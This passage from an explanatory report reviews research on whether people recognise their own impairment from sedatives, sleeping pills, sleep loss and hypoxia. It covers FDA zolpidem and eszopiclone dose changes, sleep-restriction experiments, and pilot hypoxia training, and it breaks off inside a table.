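There is less direct evidence on whether users notice. *Effects of lorazepam on saccadic eye movements* compared the same volunteers on lorazepam and on a placebo. The drug slowed their saccades, the rapid jumps the eyes make from one point to another. Volunteers felt less alert on lorazepam but did not find the tasks more demanding. How much less alert they felt had little correlation with how much their eyes slowed (−0.17 in one task and 0.05 in the other). With about 30 people, only a correlation above roughly 0.36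 would have been statistically significant, so the researchers could have missed a modest link.

After the first assessment, the volunteers could not reliably say whether they had taken lorazepam or the placebo. After the second, 25 of 30 guessed correctly, perhaps because they could now compare the two. A patient who takes the drug every day cannot make that comparison. These results suggest that how alert someone feels is a poor measure of how strongly the drug is affecting them, but they do not show that people on benzodiazepines underrate their impairment overall.

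### The morning after a sleeping pill

Sleeping pills are different because users expect the effect to be gone by morning. *Residual effects of zopiclone 7.5 mg on highway driving performance* describes a road test of people with insomnia who took sleeping pills regularly, others with insomnia who took them infrequently, and healthy sleepers. After zopiclone, weaving increased by 1.6 cm in the regular users, 2.1 cm in the infrequent users and 3.6 cm in the healthy sleepers.

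The healthy sleepers anticipated that their driving would get worse. Their average forecast fell from 86 points after the placebo to 66 after zopiclone. The regular users lowered their forecasts by only 4 points and the infrequent users by 2, and neither change was statistically significant. But their driving had also deteriorated less, and the difference between the groups in how much zopiclone changed their forecasts was not statistically significant, so these results don't show that people with insomnia are worse judges of their own driving.

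The driving instructors in this experiment rated the driving about the same after zopiclone as after the placebo, in all three groups, and saw no clear difference in how sedated people looked. Two to four centimetres of extra weaving is hard to see from the passenger seat. This casts doubt on the Maastricht city test, which relied on an instructor's judgement to show that the cannabis users had overrated their impairment. In the Dutch highway tests, the same low dose of cannabis had increased weaving by 1.1 cm in one group and 2.7 cm in another, so the users in the city test may have noticed a real effect that the instructor missed.

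### Why the FDA cut the doses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted on next-morning impairment from insomnia drugs in 2013, starting with zolpidem (Ambien). About 9 million Americans had received zolpidem from pharmacies in 2011. The safety notice, *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013), warns that people can be impaired the next morning "even if they feel fully awake".

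Driving-simulator and laboratory studies indicated that zolpidem could raise the risk of a crash at blood levels above about 50 nanograms per millilitre. In other trials, with about 250 women and 250 men, about 15% of the women and 3% of the men were still above that level eight hours after a 10 mg dose. The share was higher among women because they clear zolpidem from the body more slowly. After 12.5 mg of the extended-release version, which people take to stay asleep, it was 33% of women and 25% of men.

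The FDA halved the recommended dose for women, from 10 to 5 mg for the ordinary tablets and from 12.5 to 6.25 mg for the extended-release version. It told doctors to consider the lower doses for men as well. But eight hours after taking 6.25 mg of the extended-release version, about 15% of women and 5% of men were at or above the 50-nanogram level. In May 2013 the FDA advised people not to drive the day after taking either dose of the extended-release version.

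Zolpidem had been on the market for nearly 20 years by then. In its *Questions and Answers* on the change, the FDA says it had received about 700 reports linking the drug to impaired driving or road accidents. Many had followed media coverage of people driving while not fully awake, which is a separate side effect. The reports often left out the dose, when the person took it, when the accident happened or whether they had also been drinking, so the FDA could not tell whether the drug was to blame until it had the blood levels and the simulator results.

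The evidence that the FDA published for zolpidem covered blood levels and driving, but not how awake people felt. In 2014 the FDA described a study of a second drug, eszopiclone (Lunesta), that did measure how people felt. In the evening, 91 healthy adults aged 25 to 40 took 3 mg of eszopiclone or a comparison treatment. From 7.5 to 11.5 hours later, the researchers tested their memory and the coordination needed to keep a car in its lane, and asked how sedated and how coordinated they felt. Compared with placebo, eszopiclone impaired both memory and coordination. The impairment was worst at 7.5 hours but still large enough to matter at 11.5. Yet participants' ratings of their own sedation and coordination did not consistently differ from those after placebo.

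The healthy sleepers in the zopiclone road test expected to drive worse, while the healthy adults on eszopiclone did not consistently feel any different. This is surprising because the two drugs are closely related, and at these doses eszopiclone impaired people almost as much as zopiclone. One possible reason is that the two groups were asked different questions. People may find it easier to predict how they will handle a familiar task than to say how sedated they are.

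The FDA cut the recommended starting dose of eszopiclone from 2 mg to 1 mg for both women and men. Doctors may still raise it to 3 mg, but they should warn patients on that dose not to drive the next day, even if they feel fully awake.

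## Do people short of sleep know how impaired they are?

People who have been up all night usually know they are in poor shape, but people who sleep six hours a night for two weeks can become about as inattentive while feeling only a little sleepier than usual. This contrast comes from an experiment published in 2003, the best-known evidence that people can be badly short of sleep without realising how much it affects them. But the experiment measured how sleepy people felt, not how well they thought they were performing. Researchers who have asked people to judge their performance have had mixed results.

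### Two weeks of short nights

Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, studied 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38 in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 35 of them to spend 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed each night for 14 nights, with no naps. The other 13, in a separate experiment, stayed awake for 88 hours, missing three nights of sleep. Participants took tests every two hours while awake, including the ten-minute PVT. They also rated their sleepiness through the day on the KSS and the Stanford Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (about to fall asleep).

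The 8-hour group had hardly more lapses at the end than at the start. In the 4-hour and 6-hour groups, lapses kept increasing until the last day, in almost a straight line. The paper's abstract equates these deficits with "up to 2 nights" without sleep, but that applies only to the 4-hour group. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a summary by a scheduling company, gives the results for each group:

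| Schedule | Waking time beyond the limit | Lapses at the end | Rise in Stanford rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours in bed, 14 nights | 30 hours | as after one night awake | about 1 point |
| 4 hours in bed, 14 nights | 58 hours | as after two nights awake | about 1 point |
| 88 hours awake | 72 hours | three nights awake | more than 2 points |

The limit in the second column is 15.84 hours awake at a stretch. In the researchers' statistical model, lapses increase in proportion to the total time people spend awake beyond that limit. Someone who spends 4 hours in bed each night is awake for 20 hours a day, which exceeds the limit by 4.16 hours a day, or about 58 hours over 14 days.

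Sleepiness ratings, by contrast, rose when the short nights began and then levelled off. They did not distinguish the 4-hour group from the 6-hour group, although the 4-hour group performed clearly worse. The researchers described each curve by a number that is 1 for a straight line and smaller for a curve that flattens. For the Stanford ratings, it was 0.86 during the 88 hours awake and 0.24 during the short nights. If this number is an exponent applied to the days elapsed, 0.24 means that more than half of the two-week rise came after the first short night. Ratings rose twice as far in the people kept awake for 88 hours, so the short-night ratings had not levelled off simply because they had reached the top of the scale.

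People who stayed awake for 88 hours felt sleepier as their attention lapsed more often, but people on short nights did not. One likely reason is that sleepiness reflects the pressure to sleep, and even a short night relieves most of that pressure, while the loss of attention carries over into the next day. Sleep researchers gauge the pressure by the strength of slow brain waves called delta waves. On the short schedules, delta activity responded at first and then hardly changed, much like the sleepiness ratings. People who are short of sleep also tend to keep their deep sleep and lose the lighter stages. People who stayed awake for 88 hours got no such relief, and in the first four hours of their recovery sleep, delta activity was 72% above its normal level.

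The ratings show that sleepiness stopped being a useful warning after the first few days. They do not establish that participants were "largely unaware" of their growing deficits, as Van Dongen and colleagues inferred, because people can feel no sleepier than last week and still know that they have become slower. These participants had some reason to know, since they took the PVT, a reaction-time test, about a hundred times, and it normally displays each reaction time immediately.

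The comparison with nights awake is rough because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the 88-hour experiment, all 13 of its participants were men, and the other groups had only 9 to 13 members each.

### Feeling recovered too soon

A second experiment from the same year also tested people as they returned to normal nights. Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues (2003), in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, recruited 66 people with licences to drive commercial vehicles. Each spent 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours a night in bed for seven nights, then 8 hours a night for three recovery nights. Four times a day they took the PVT and rated themselves on the Stanford scale.

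Only the 3-hour group's sleepiness ratings rose significantly, although the 5-hour group reacted more slowly than normal from the third day and had more lapses from the sixth. The 3-hour group's ratings were up by the second day, a day before its lapses increased. After that, its ratings rose only a little, although it had more lapses on the seventh day than on the third, fourth or fifth.

During the recovery days, the 3-hour group's sleepiness returned to its starting level, but its reaction speed did not. Lapses fell sharply after the first long night of sleep but stayed above normal. A driver who sleeps too little all week and then gets full nights over the weekend may therefore feel completely recovered on Monday and still react more slowly than usual.

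Belenky and colleagues could have missed a small rise in the 5-hour group's sleepiness, because their PVT analysis had 13 to 16 people per group. Their results on performance also differ from those of Van Dongen and colleagues. In Belenky's 5-hour and 7-hour groups, reaction speed fell and then seemed to settle at a lower level. If moderate sleep loss affects performance this way, a levelling off in sleepiness would be less misleading, because performance would level off too.

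### The biological night

The gap between how alert people feel and how they perform also depends on the time of day. This is hard to study because people who are awake at 4 a.m. have usually been awake for a long time. To separate the effects of time of day and time awake, researchers have volunteers live for weeks without clocks or daylight on "days" much longer than 24 hours. The body clock cannot adjust to such a schedule and keeps roughly its own pace, so volunteers are sometimes freshly awake in the middle of their biological night, the hours when the clock promotes sleep.

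In *Mismatch between subjective alertness and objective performance under sleep restriction* (2012), Zhou, Ferguson and colleagues put 27 young men on 28-hour days and restricted the sleep of some of the men. The mismatch was greatest during the biological night, when the sleep-restricted men tended to overestimate how well they were functioning.

Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance*, analysed a more extreme version in which 17 volunteers lived on "days" of nearly 43 hours. Nine spent the equivalent of 5.6 hours in bed per 24 hours, and the other eight spent the equivalent of 8. Participants rated their alertness from 0 to 100 by marking a line. The table compares their best hours (2 to 10 hours after waking, in the biological day) with their worst (20 to 28 hours after waking, in the biological night).

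| | Average reaction time | Average alertness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short of sleep, best hours | 297 ms | 83 |
| Enough sleep, best hours | 306 ms | 74 |
| Short of sleep, worst hours | 2,614 ms | 29 |
| Enough sleep, worst hours | 571 ms | 42 |

In their best hours, people who were short of sleep reacted as fast as the others and felt, if anything, more alert, so they would have had no sign of a problem. In their worst hours, they took more than two and a half seconds on average to respond. They felt much less alert then, but their alertness ratings were only 13 points below those of people who reacted more than four times as fast.

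How alert people felt was an especially poor guide to how attentive they were when they had a large sleep debt and had woken only 2 to 10 hours earlier, but were in their biological night. Many night-shift workers are in this position every week. They sleep during the day, feel reasonably fresh when they start work, and take this as a sign that they will stay attentive.

Night workers can also overestimate their impairment. Sundelin and colleagues cite a study by Nishimura and colleagues in which nurses on a night shift were more pessimistic about their reaction times, although their performance had barely suffered. They remained more pessimistic after the researchers adjusted for how long they had slept and been awake.

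### Evidence that people notice

Sleepiness did not level off in an earlier experiment. In *Cumulative sleepiness, mood disturbance, and psychomotor vigilance performance decrements*, Dinges and colleagues (1997) restricted 16 young adults to about five hours of sleep a night for a week. Participants' sleepiness on the Stanford scale rose along with their PVT lapses, and both changed most in the first two days and the last two. Changes in how people felt tended to come a day before changes in performance, which suggests that feelings can give early warning of impairment.

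This is hard to reconcile with the results from Belenky and colleagues' 5-hour group, which slept slightly less per night for the same number of nights, used the same sleepiness scale and did not report a significant change. The volunteers in the 1997 experiment were probably younger than Belenky and colleagues' drivers, who were around 40 on average. All 16 volunteers lost sleep, so there was no rested group to show whether a week of repeated testing may also have contributed to their fatigue. Van Dongen and colleagues' experiment lasted twice as long, and a gap that opens slowly would be easier to see after 14 nights than after 7. None of these differences clearly explains the disagreement.

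Self-judgement during total sleep loss looks better in experiments where people rate their performance, and not only their sleepiness. Sundelin and colleagues cite work by Baranski as evidence that people judge their own performance about as accurately during sleep deprivation as before it. They also warn that experiments that kept people awake for 40 to 66 hours, including some of Baranski's, have had inconsistent results. Sleep-deprived people have been found to be overconfident, underconfident, more accurate or unchanged, and the groups were often very small.

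In one of the experiments they summarise, Boardman and colleagues compared both kinds of sleep loss on a single task, testing whether people noticed their own errors as they made them. After three nights of restricted sleep, participants were aware of fewer of their errors, but after one night with no sleep they noticed about as many as after a full night. This matches the contrast that Van Dongen and colleagues found, and this experiment measured awareness of errors directly.

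Even mild sleep loss can lead people to rate their own performance lower. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* (Saksvik-Lehouillier, Saksvik and colleagues, 2020), 52 young adults slept normally at home for a week and then about two hours less than usual for three nights. On five mornings, they took a test that required pressing a button for every letter shown on a screen except X. After the short nights, they responded faster but wrongly pressed for X more often. Their ratings of their own performance fell from 5.0 out of 10 on the last morning after normal sleep to 4.1 after one short night and 4.0 after three.

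So these people did not mistake their greater speed for better performance. It is less clear whether they had noticed their errors. They made about as many wrong presses after the first short night as on the first morning of the study, when they had rated themselves 4.7. Their mood had also been getting worse throughout, and they knew they were short of sleep. Either could have lowered their ratings even if they had noticed no errors.

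### Sleepy drivers

On the road, drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness do give some indication of how they are about to drive. In *Extended Driving Impairs Nocturnal Driving Performances* (Sagaspe, Taillard and colleagues, 2008), 14 young men drove on a French motorway on three nights, from 3 to 5 a.m., from 1 to 5 a.m. and from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. An instructor with a second set of controls sat beside them. The researchers counted how often the car strayed over a lane marking in the last hour of each drive and compared this with the count for the first hour of the longest drive (9 to 10 p.m.).

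| Drive | Line crossings in the last hour, relative to 9–10 p.m. | Average KSS before the last hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 p.m. | 1 | 2.6 |
| 3–5 a.m. | 6 times as many | 6.8 |
| 1–5 a.m. | 15 times as many | 7.4 |
| 9 p.m.–5 a.m. | 24 times as many | 8.0 |

The drivers gave these ratings before the hour in which the researchers counted line crossings. In the two longer drives, those who had felt sleepier crossed the line more often (a correlation of 0.61 in both). With 14 drivers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to nearly 0.9. According to Sundelin and colleagues, Cai and colleagues found that drivers' awareness of their sleepiness, and of driving badly, predicts how badly they drive.

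These drivers knew that they were much sleepier at night than in the evening, but they were less able to tell different levels of impairment apart. After eight hours at the wheel they crossed the line four times as often as after two, yet their sleepiness ratings did not differ significantly between the three night drives. A driver with a high KSS rating therefore has good reason to stop, but can't reliably use the rating to decide whether they can manage another hour. The drivers also had to rate themselves at set times, whereas someone driving alone at night has nobody to prompt them and may not pull over even if they notice that they are sleepy.

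### What a rating adds to prediction

Bermudez and colleagues tested how well people's ratings of their own alertness predict their performance within the next 45 minutes or so. They compared the ratings with three other predictors that an employer could estimate without asking how anyone feels: body-clock phase, hours since waking and sleep debt.

The alertness rating was the best single predictor of reaction time and of scores in arithmetic and symbol matching. Alone, it accounted for 53% of the variation in reaction times (on a logarithmic scale). The three facts together accounted for 66%, and adding the rating raised this to 73%, so the rating provides a modest amount of information that the clock and the sleep log do not. It was more useful for arithmetic, where the best model used only the rating and the body clock, and adding sleep debt did not help.

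Most of these models had been fitted to each individual. When the researchers used one curve for everybody, the share of variation explained dropped to 40%. Two people can both give a rating of 60 when one is reacting quickly and the other very slowly. *Individual differences in subjective and objective alertness in sleep deprivation* (Leproult and colleagues, 2003) had similarly found that how much less alert a person feels after losing sleep is a stable trait, and so is how much worse they perform, but the two are unrelated. Someone who believes they cope well with lost sleep may just feel its effects less, without performing any better.

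People's ratings of their own alertness were of limited use for predicting lapses. When they rated their alertness at 42.6 or lower, 92% of ten-minute sessions contained at least one lapse. When they rated it at 83.4 or higher, 56% still did. Across all 5,026 sessions, 73% contained a lapse, so always predicting one would have been right 73% of the time. Sessions were more likely than not to be free of lapses only at ratings above about 89. Using the ratings to predict whether a session would contain a lapse would have raised the success rate by just one percentage point.

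That is a harsh test, because one slow response in ten minutes is common and not very serious. Ratings are better at identifying very bad sessions. But people who feel fully alert cannot conclude that they will be attentive for the next ten minutes.

### Judging one's performance on five tests

Sundelin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments that asked people about their performance. The day after the night awake, the sleepless and rested groups each took five short tests on a phone, three times. The tests covered reaction time, adding two-digit numbers, remembering a list of words, remembering the order in which squares lit up, and naming the colour a word was printed in when the word named a different colour. After each test, participants rated how well they had done from 1 to 9.

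People who had been awake all night rated themselves lower than rested people did. 51% of their ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 68% in the rested group. As a group, they were right to rate themselves lower, because they did somewhat worse on most of the tests.

Sundelin and colleagues then checked each person's self-rating, counting it as correct if the rating and the person's performance were both above the median or both below it. Sleep-deprived people were correct 55% of the time and rested people 59%, when guessing would give about 50%. The researchers had decided that a difference of 10 percentage points between the groups would matter in practice, and they put the probability of a difference that large at less than 1%.

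This result doesn't show that sleep loss leaves self-knowledge intact. As the researchers acknowledge, the rested group's judgments were so close to guessing that the sleepless group's could hardly have been worse. Participants also had to judge whether they were in the top half at adding numbers on a phone, with no way to find out how fast other people were. A tired doctor needs to know whether she is performing worse than she normally does, which the experiment could not test because the sleepless and rested groups were different people.

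On the square-order test, median performance was identical in the two groups, at 80% correct in all three sessions, but only 45% of the sleepless group's ratings were at or above the median, compared with 63% of the rested group's. The sleepless participants may have marked themselves down because the test felt harder, or because they assumed that anyone who has been up all night does badly. Sundelin and colleagues consider both explanations and cannot choose between them. In either case, people would be lowering their marks because they knew they were tired, and would lower them by about the same amount whether or not their performance on that test had suffered.

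People can use that knowledge after a night awake, because they can hardly forget that they have not slept. It is much harder to use after two weeks of six-hour nights, because many people consider six hours normal and their sleepiness is by then barely increasing from day to day.

### Sleepiness questionnaires and sleep apnoea

Doctors often need to know how sleepy a patient usually is. This matters most for people with sleep apnoea, whose upper airway repeatedly closes during sleep and who have more road accidents than other drivers. Doctors usually use the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, a questionnaire on which people rate how likely they are to doze off in everyday situations. Scores range from 0 to 24.

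In *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents* (2026), Aksoy, Arbatli and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 51 male professional drivers whom doctors had referred for suspected sleep apnoea or similar disorders. After a night of monitored sleep, the men drove a simulator for 50 minutes on a dull road with little traffic. A camera recorded their eyes, and software classed them as drowsy when their eyes were closed for at least 30% of the time or for two seconds at a stretch.

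The number of drowsiness-related accidents that drivers had in the simulator was correlated with the time they spent drowsy, according to the camera (0.46), but not with their Epworth scores (−0.02). Of the drivers with moderate or severe apnoea, 72% had at least one such accident, compared with 40% of those with mild apnoea or none. The two groups' average Epworth scores were almost the same, at 7.5 and 6.9.

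However, the comparison is biased in the camera's favour. The researchers counted an accident as drowsiness-related only if it happened during a drowsy episode or within 30 seconds of one. On average, drivers spent about 24 of the 50 minutes in such episodes, so an accident unrelated to drowsiness had a roughly even chance of being counted, and a higher chance if the driver was drowsy for longer. This alone would produce some correlation between time spent drowsy and the accidents counted. When the researchers included accidents of every kind, the difference between the two apnoea groups was no longer statistically significant. They did not report how Epworth scores correlated with that total.

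The questionnaire also covers dozing in recent weeks, while the camera measured drowsiness on one morning after a night in a sleep laboratory. A KSS rating during the drive would have been a fairer test of whether the men knew how sleepy they were. An earlier study of some of the same participants had collected such ratings, but Aksoy and colleagues did not compare them with the accidents. Professional drivers can also lose their licence or job if they admit to sleepiness, so some of the low scores may have come from men who knew how sleepy they were but did not report it.

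## Why does lack of oxygen give so little warning?

A pilot who runs short of oxygen can pass out within minutes and may feel well until shortly before. People who miss a night's sleep, by contrast, feel sleepy for hours before they drop off. Most people who are short of oxygen do get symptoms, but the symptoms are vague, differ from person to person and also occur in people who have plenty of oxygen. Boshers slightly overstates the problem in *Beware of Hypoxia*, a safety article for pilots from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which says that the human body has no effective warning system against lack of oxygen.

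### From thin air to poor judgement

Oxygen makes up about 21% of the air at any altitude where airliners fly. But air pressure falls as an aircraft climbs, and it takes pressure to move oxygen from the lungs into the blood. Water vapour in the airways accounts for 47 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) of the pressure at every altitude, so the oxygen pressure of the air that reaches the lungs is:

oxygen pressure = (air pressure − 47) × 0.209

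At sea level, where air pressure is 760 mmHg, this gives 149 mmHg. At 25,000 feet (7,620 metres), where air pressure is about 282 mmHg, the result is 49 mmHg, a third as much.

The first part of this fall has little effect on how much oxygen the blood carries, because haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that binds oxygen, still fills almost completely when the oxygen pressure is somewhat low. It holds much less once the pressure drops further. Oxygen saturation is a measure of how full the haemoglobin is, and it is 97–99% in a healthy person at sea level. *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation* (Shaw, Cabre and Gant, 2021) gives typical values of 85–95% at 10,000 feet, 70–85% at 15,000 feet and less than 65% at 25,000 feet.

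Lack of oxygen gives little warning because the urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide. When people hold their breath, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and this is most of what makes them desperate to inhale. At altitude they keep breathing it out, so it does not build up. Separate sensors in the neck, the carotid bodies, do respond to low oxygen by making people breathe more, but the extra breathing removes carbon dioxide, which weakens the main urge to breathe.

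In *Physiological equivalence of normobaric and hypobaric exposures of humans to 25,000 feet*, Self, Mandella and colleagues (2011) measured this in 20 volunteers who spent five minutes at a simulated 25,000 feet. After four minutes in a low-pressure chamber, their average oxygen saturation was 62%, and the carbon dioxide pressure in their lungs was 28 mmHg, compared with about 40 normally at sea level. At lower altitudes, people may hardly breathe more at all. In *Flight Performance During Exposure to Acute Hypobaric Hypoxia*, Steinman, van den Oord and colleagues (2017) had 12 pilots use a flight simulator inside a low-pressure chamber. At a simulated 15,000 feet, the pilots' saturation averaged 72%, yet they took fewer breaths per minute than near ground level, and the amount of air they breathed did not change significantly.

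Low carbon dioxide causes its own symptoms, including dizziness, tingling and a feeling of unreality, and narrows the blood vessels in the brain. According to Shaw and colleagues, the effects of overbreathing can be the first sign of hypoxia at moderate altitudes. But they are ambiguous, because people who breathe too fast out of anxiety get them too.

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20–25% of its energy at rest, so a lack of oxygen affects it early. It loses some abilities before others. Shaw and colleagues report that people may get worse at complex or unfamiliar tasks between 6,500 and 12,000 feet, but may still sort cards normally until their oxygen saturation falls below 65%, typically above 18,000 feet. Between 15,000 and 20,000 feet, people may become confused, fixate on one task and lose critical judgement, and some become euphoric. Most remain conscious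 at these altitudes, so a pilot can keep flying by habit after losing the ability to work out that something is wrong.

The effects vary a good deal between people and tests. *Effects of Acute Hypoxic Exposure in Simulated Altitude in Healthy Adults*, which combines 37 studies, found that hypoxia impaired reaction time, accuracy and memory, but found no significant change in attention.

### The Zenith

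The best-known description of this state comes from the French balloonist Gaston Tissandier. On 15 April 1875, he took off from Paris in the balloon *Zenith* with Joseph Crocé-Spinelli and Théodore Sivel to make scientific observations at high altitude. They carried bags of oxygen-enriched air to breathe. The physiologist Paul Bert, who had tested such mixtures on them in his low-pressure chamber, had written to warn them that they were taking too little, but his letter arrived too late.

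Tissandier later wrote that at about 7,500 metres (24,600 feet) the body and mind weaken gradually, without the person noticing. He felt no pain and no concern about the danger. He felt an inner joy and was glad to be rising. He had written in his notebook, barely legibly, that his hands were frozen and that the crew were all well. Sivel asked the others whether he should throw out ballast to go higher, and they agreed.

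Soon afterwards Tissandier wanted to reach for the oxygen tube but could not lift his arm. His mind still seemed clear to him, and he could see from the barometer that they were passing 8,000 metres. He tried to tell his companions but could not move his tongue, and then he lost consciousness. The balloon reached about 8,600 metres. Tissandier came round as it descended, passed out again after it rose a second time, and then woke to find both companions dead.

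Much of this is the recollection of a man who had been short of oxygen and very cold. But he wrote the notes during the ascent, so he did not just imagine later that he had felt well. He had oxygen within reach and knew what it was for, but by the time he decided he needed it, he could no longer use it.

### Time of useful consciousness

Aviation doctors call the time available for such a decision the time of useful consciousness. It runs from the loss of the oxygen supply to the point where a person can no longer do what is needed to survive, such as putting on a mask or descending. Shaw and colleagues give these estimates:

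| Altitude | Time of useful consciousness | After a sudden loss of cabin pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 ft (5,486 m) | 20–30 minutes | 10–15 minutes |
| 22,000 ft (6,706 m) | 10 minutes | 5–6 minutes |
| 25,000 ft (7,620 m) | 3–5 minutes | 1.5–2.5 minutes |
| 30,000 ft (9,144 m) | 1–2 minutes | 30–60 seconds |
| 35,000 ft (10,668 m) | 30–60 seconds | 0–15 seconds |
| 40,000 ft (12,192 m) | 15–20 seconds | almost none |

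The times are shorter after a sudden loss of pressure because the air in the lungs expands and carries oxygen out with it.

Pilots cannot count on having all of this time. The figures are averages for healthy people at rest, and physical effort shortens the time. Researchers have used very different tests to decide when consciousness stops being useful, from sorting cards to adding two-digit numbers. Saving an aircraft is harder than sorting cards, so Shaw and colleagues suspect that the published times are too long. Flight Safety Foundation's *For Lack of a Mask* adds that a pilot's ability to make decisions begins to decline almost immediately.

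Pilots also lose some of the time they have to act before they notice anything wrong. Shaw and colleagues cite a study in which military jet pilots first recognised hypoxia when their oxygen saturation had fallen to about 75%. In a study by Self and colleagues, volunteers' saturation fell by about 20 percentage points in the first minute at 25,000 feet. By the fifth minute, many were too incapacitated to blow into a tube for a breath sample.

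These volunteers also marked their symptoms on a checklist after one, three and four minutes. In the low-pressure chamber, they did not report reliably more symptoms at three or four minutes than at one, although their saturation kept falling. Similarly, the feeling of drunkenness levels off while blood alcohol is still rising. But symptoms do not always level off as hypoxia gets worse. When the same people breathed low-oxygen air at ground level that afternoon, they reported more symptoms at three minutes than at one.

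If an aircraft suddenly loses pressure, the crew will usually notice and can put on masks without waiting for symptoms. Their ability to recognise their own impairment matters more when the pressure falls slowly or the cabin never pressurises properly, as on Helios Airways flight 522 in 2005.

### Do pilots notice?

Some experiments suggest that people notice hypoxia quite early. In a study by Steinman and colleagues, 12 pilots each flew a 37-minute course by instruments at simulated altitudes of 300, 10,000 and 15,000 feet, in varying order and without knowing the altitude. They collected penalty points for straying from the course. The median penalty was about 111,500 points at 300 feet and 120,400 at 15,000 feet, an 8% increase that was not statistically significant.

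The pilots also rated themselves on the seven-point Stanford Sleepiness Scale. After about 20 minutes at 15,000 feet, just before the flight, their median rating was 2, compared with 1 near the ground. By the end of the flight it was 4, which means somewhat foggy. So they felt worse even though their flying had not clearly deteriorated. They may still not have known why, because half an hour of instrument flying could also have made them foggy through fatigue or boredom.

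A later experiment tested whether military helicopter crews would identify hypoxia during a demanding flight. Eight two-pilot Dutch Apache crews flew simulated combat missions twice on the same day. On one flight they breathed normal air through their masks, and on the other a mixture with 11.4% oxygen, equivalent to breathing air at 15,000 feet. They did not know which was which, and the order varied. An instructor scored whether they carried out flying procedures correctly and whether they took account of power lines, restricted zones, friendly troops and other things around them.

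The researchers could analyse three missions by seven of the crews. On low oxygen, the crews missed 28 items in their surroundings, compared with 12 on normal air. They also made more procedural errors (a median of 5, compared with 3) and took longer, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only seven crews, the researchers could easily have overlooked a moderate loss of flying skill. The difference in missed items was only just significant (p = 0.046).

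All the pilots had trained in recognising hypoxia, and the researchers had told them to report any they noticed. None did during the low-oxygen flight. In the debriefing, one of the 14 said he had noticed it but kept quiet. Two others had had headaches without realising they were hypoxic. Yet after both flights, six of the seven crews correctly identified the low-oxygen one. Seven crews who were guessing would do that well about one time in 16, so these crews had probably noticed some difference. Like the volunteers who took lorazepam, they could compare two sessions, which a pilot on a real flight cannot do.

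The pattern of errors may help explain why the crews noticed so little. Pilots can tell whether they are holding their course and following the checklist, and by that standard these crews were doing reasonably well. If a pilot overlooks a power line and does not hit it, he gets no sign of the mistake. The researchers also suspect that the pilots were too busy to pay attention to their own symptoms. In an ordinary training chamber, they would have been sitting still and watching for symptoms.

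### False alarms

The helicopter study shows how often pilots missed hypoxia, but good detection also means not reporting hypoxia when there is none. *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure* (Hanakova, Socha and colleagues, 2026) tested for both kinds of error in 23 young adults, 17 of them active pilots. None had formal training in recognising hypoxia. They breathed normal air through a mask for 15 minutes and then, after a break, 9% oxygen, equivalent to 20,300 feet, for another 15 minutes. They worked on two mental tests throughout and had to say as soon as they believed they were hypoxic.

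Thirteen of the 23 people (57%) reported hypoxia on low oxygen, but five (22%) had reported it on normal air. Four people reported it both times, so only nine reported it on low oxygen but not on normal air.

The symptoms were no more specific. Confusion or disorientation, which pilots learn to treat as a sign of hypoxia, affected 83% of participants on low oxygen and 74% on normal air. The rate on normal air may have been so high because the tests were confusing. Nausea affected 30% on low oxygen and nobody on normal air, but after the researchers corrected for comparing 15 symptoms, none was significantly more common on low oxygen.

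Every two minutes, participants also rated their concentration and how comfortable their breathing was, from 1 to 10. On low oxygen, they typically rated their concentration about half a point lower and their breathing 1.3 points lower. Breathing was the only rating that declined significantly faster on low oxygen than on normal air. But people with lower saturation did not find breathing noticeably harder than the others did. The correlations were between −0.23 and 0.18, although a sample of 23 is too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

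These participants rated their concentration lower but performed no worse on either test, and if anything were slightly faster on one. They may have been too pessimistic, or practice could have made up for a real loss of concentration, because everyone took the tests on normal air first. The order could also have affected the ratings, since people may be more tired or more watchful the second time.

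Shaw and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study with a similar balance of errors. More than 20% of participants failed to start the emergency procedure when they were hypoxic, and 17% started it when they were not.

These experiments did not measure whether hypoxia makes people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. One mountaineering expedition did, using the ratio meta-d′/d′, which corrects for how well people perform on the task. *Baseline Psychological Traits Contribute to Lake Louise Acute Mountain Sickness Score* reports that at 2,624 metres the climbers' ratios had no significant association with their oxygen saturation. But the group was small, and people commonly become confused at about twice that altitude, so the result is weak evidence about a pilot at 25,000 feet.

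### Training pilots to recognise their symptoms

Air forces try to teach aircrew to recognise hypoxia by making them hypoxic on purpose. Trainees sit in a low-pressure chamber or breathe low-oxygen air through a mask, note what they feel, and practise the emergency procedure. NATO recommends a refresher at least every five years. The idea is that each person has a characteristic set of symptoms, sometimes called a hypoxic signature, which they can learn once and recognise later. Boshers tells pilots that their symptoms will stay "relatively constant" throughout their flying careers.

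Tu, Chiang and colleagues, in *Comparison of hypobaric hypoxia symptoms*, tested this with 341 military aircrew in Taiwan, most of them pilots. Before a refresher session at a simulated 25,000 feet, the aircrew listed the symptoms they remembered from their previous session, about four years earlier. Straight after the refresher, they listed the symptoms they had felt this time. Across the group, the most common symptoms were much the same in both lists. For example, 47% remembered poor concentration from the earlier session and 44% experienced it in the refresher.

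Those totals do not show that the same people had the same symptoms. Tu and colleagues also published how many people reported each symptom both times, which makes it possible to compare those who remembered a symptom with those who did not:

| Symptom | Had it in the new session, of those who remembered it | Had it in the new session, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Poor concentration | 104 of 161 (65%) | 47 of 180 (26%) |
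| Impaired thinking | 70 of 138 (51%) | 41 of 203 (20%) |
| Visual disturbance | 56 of 97 (58%) | 47 of 244 (19%) |
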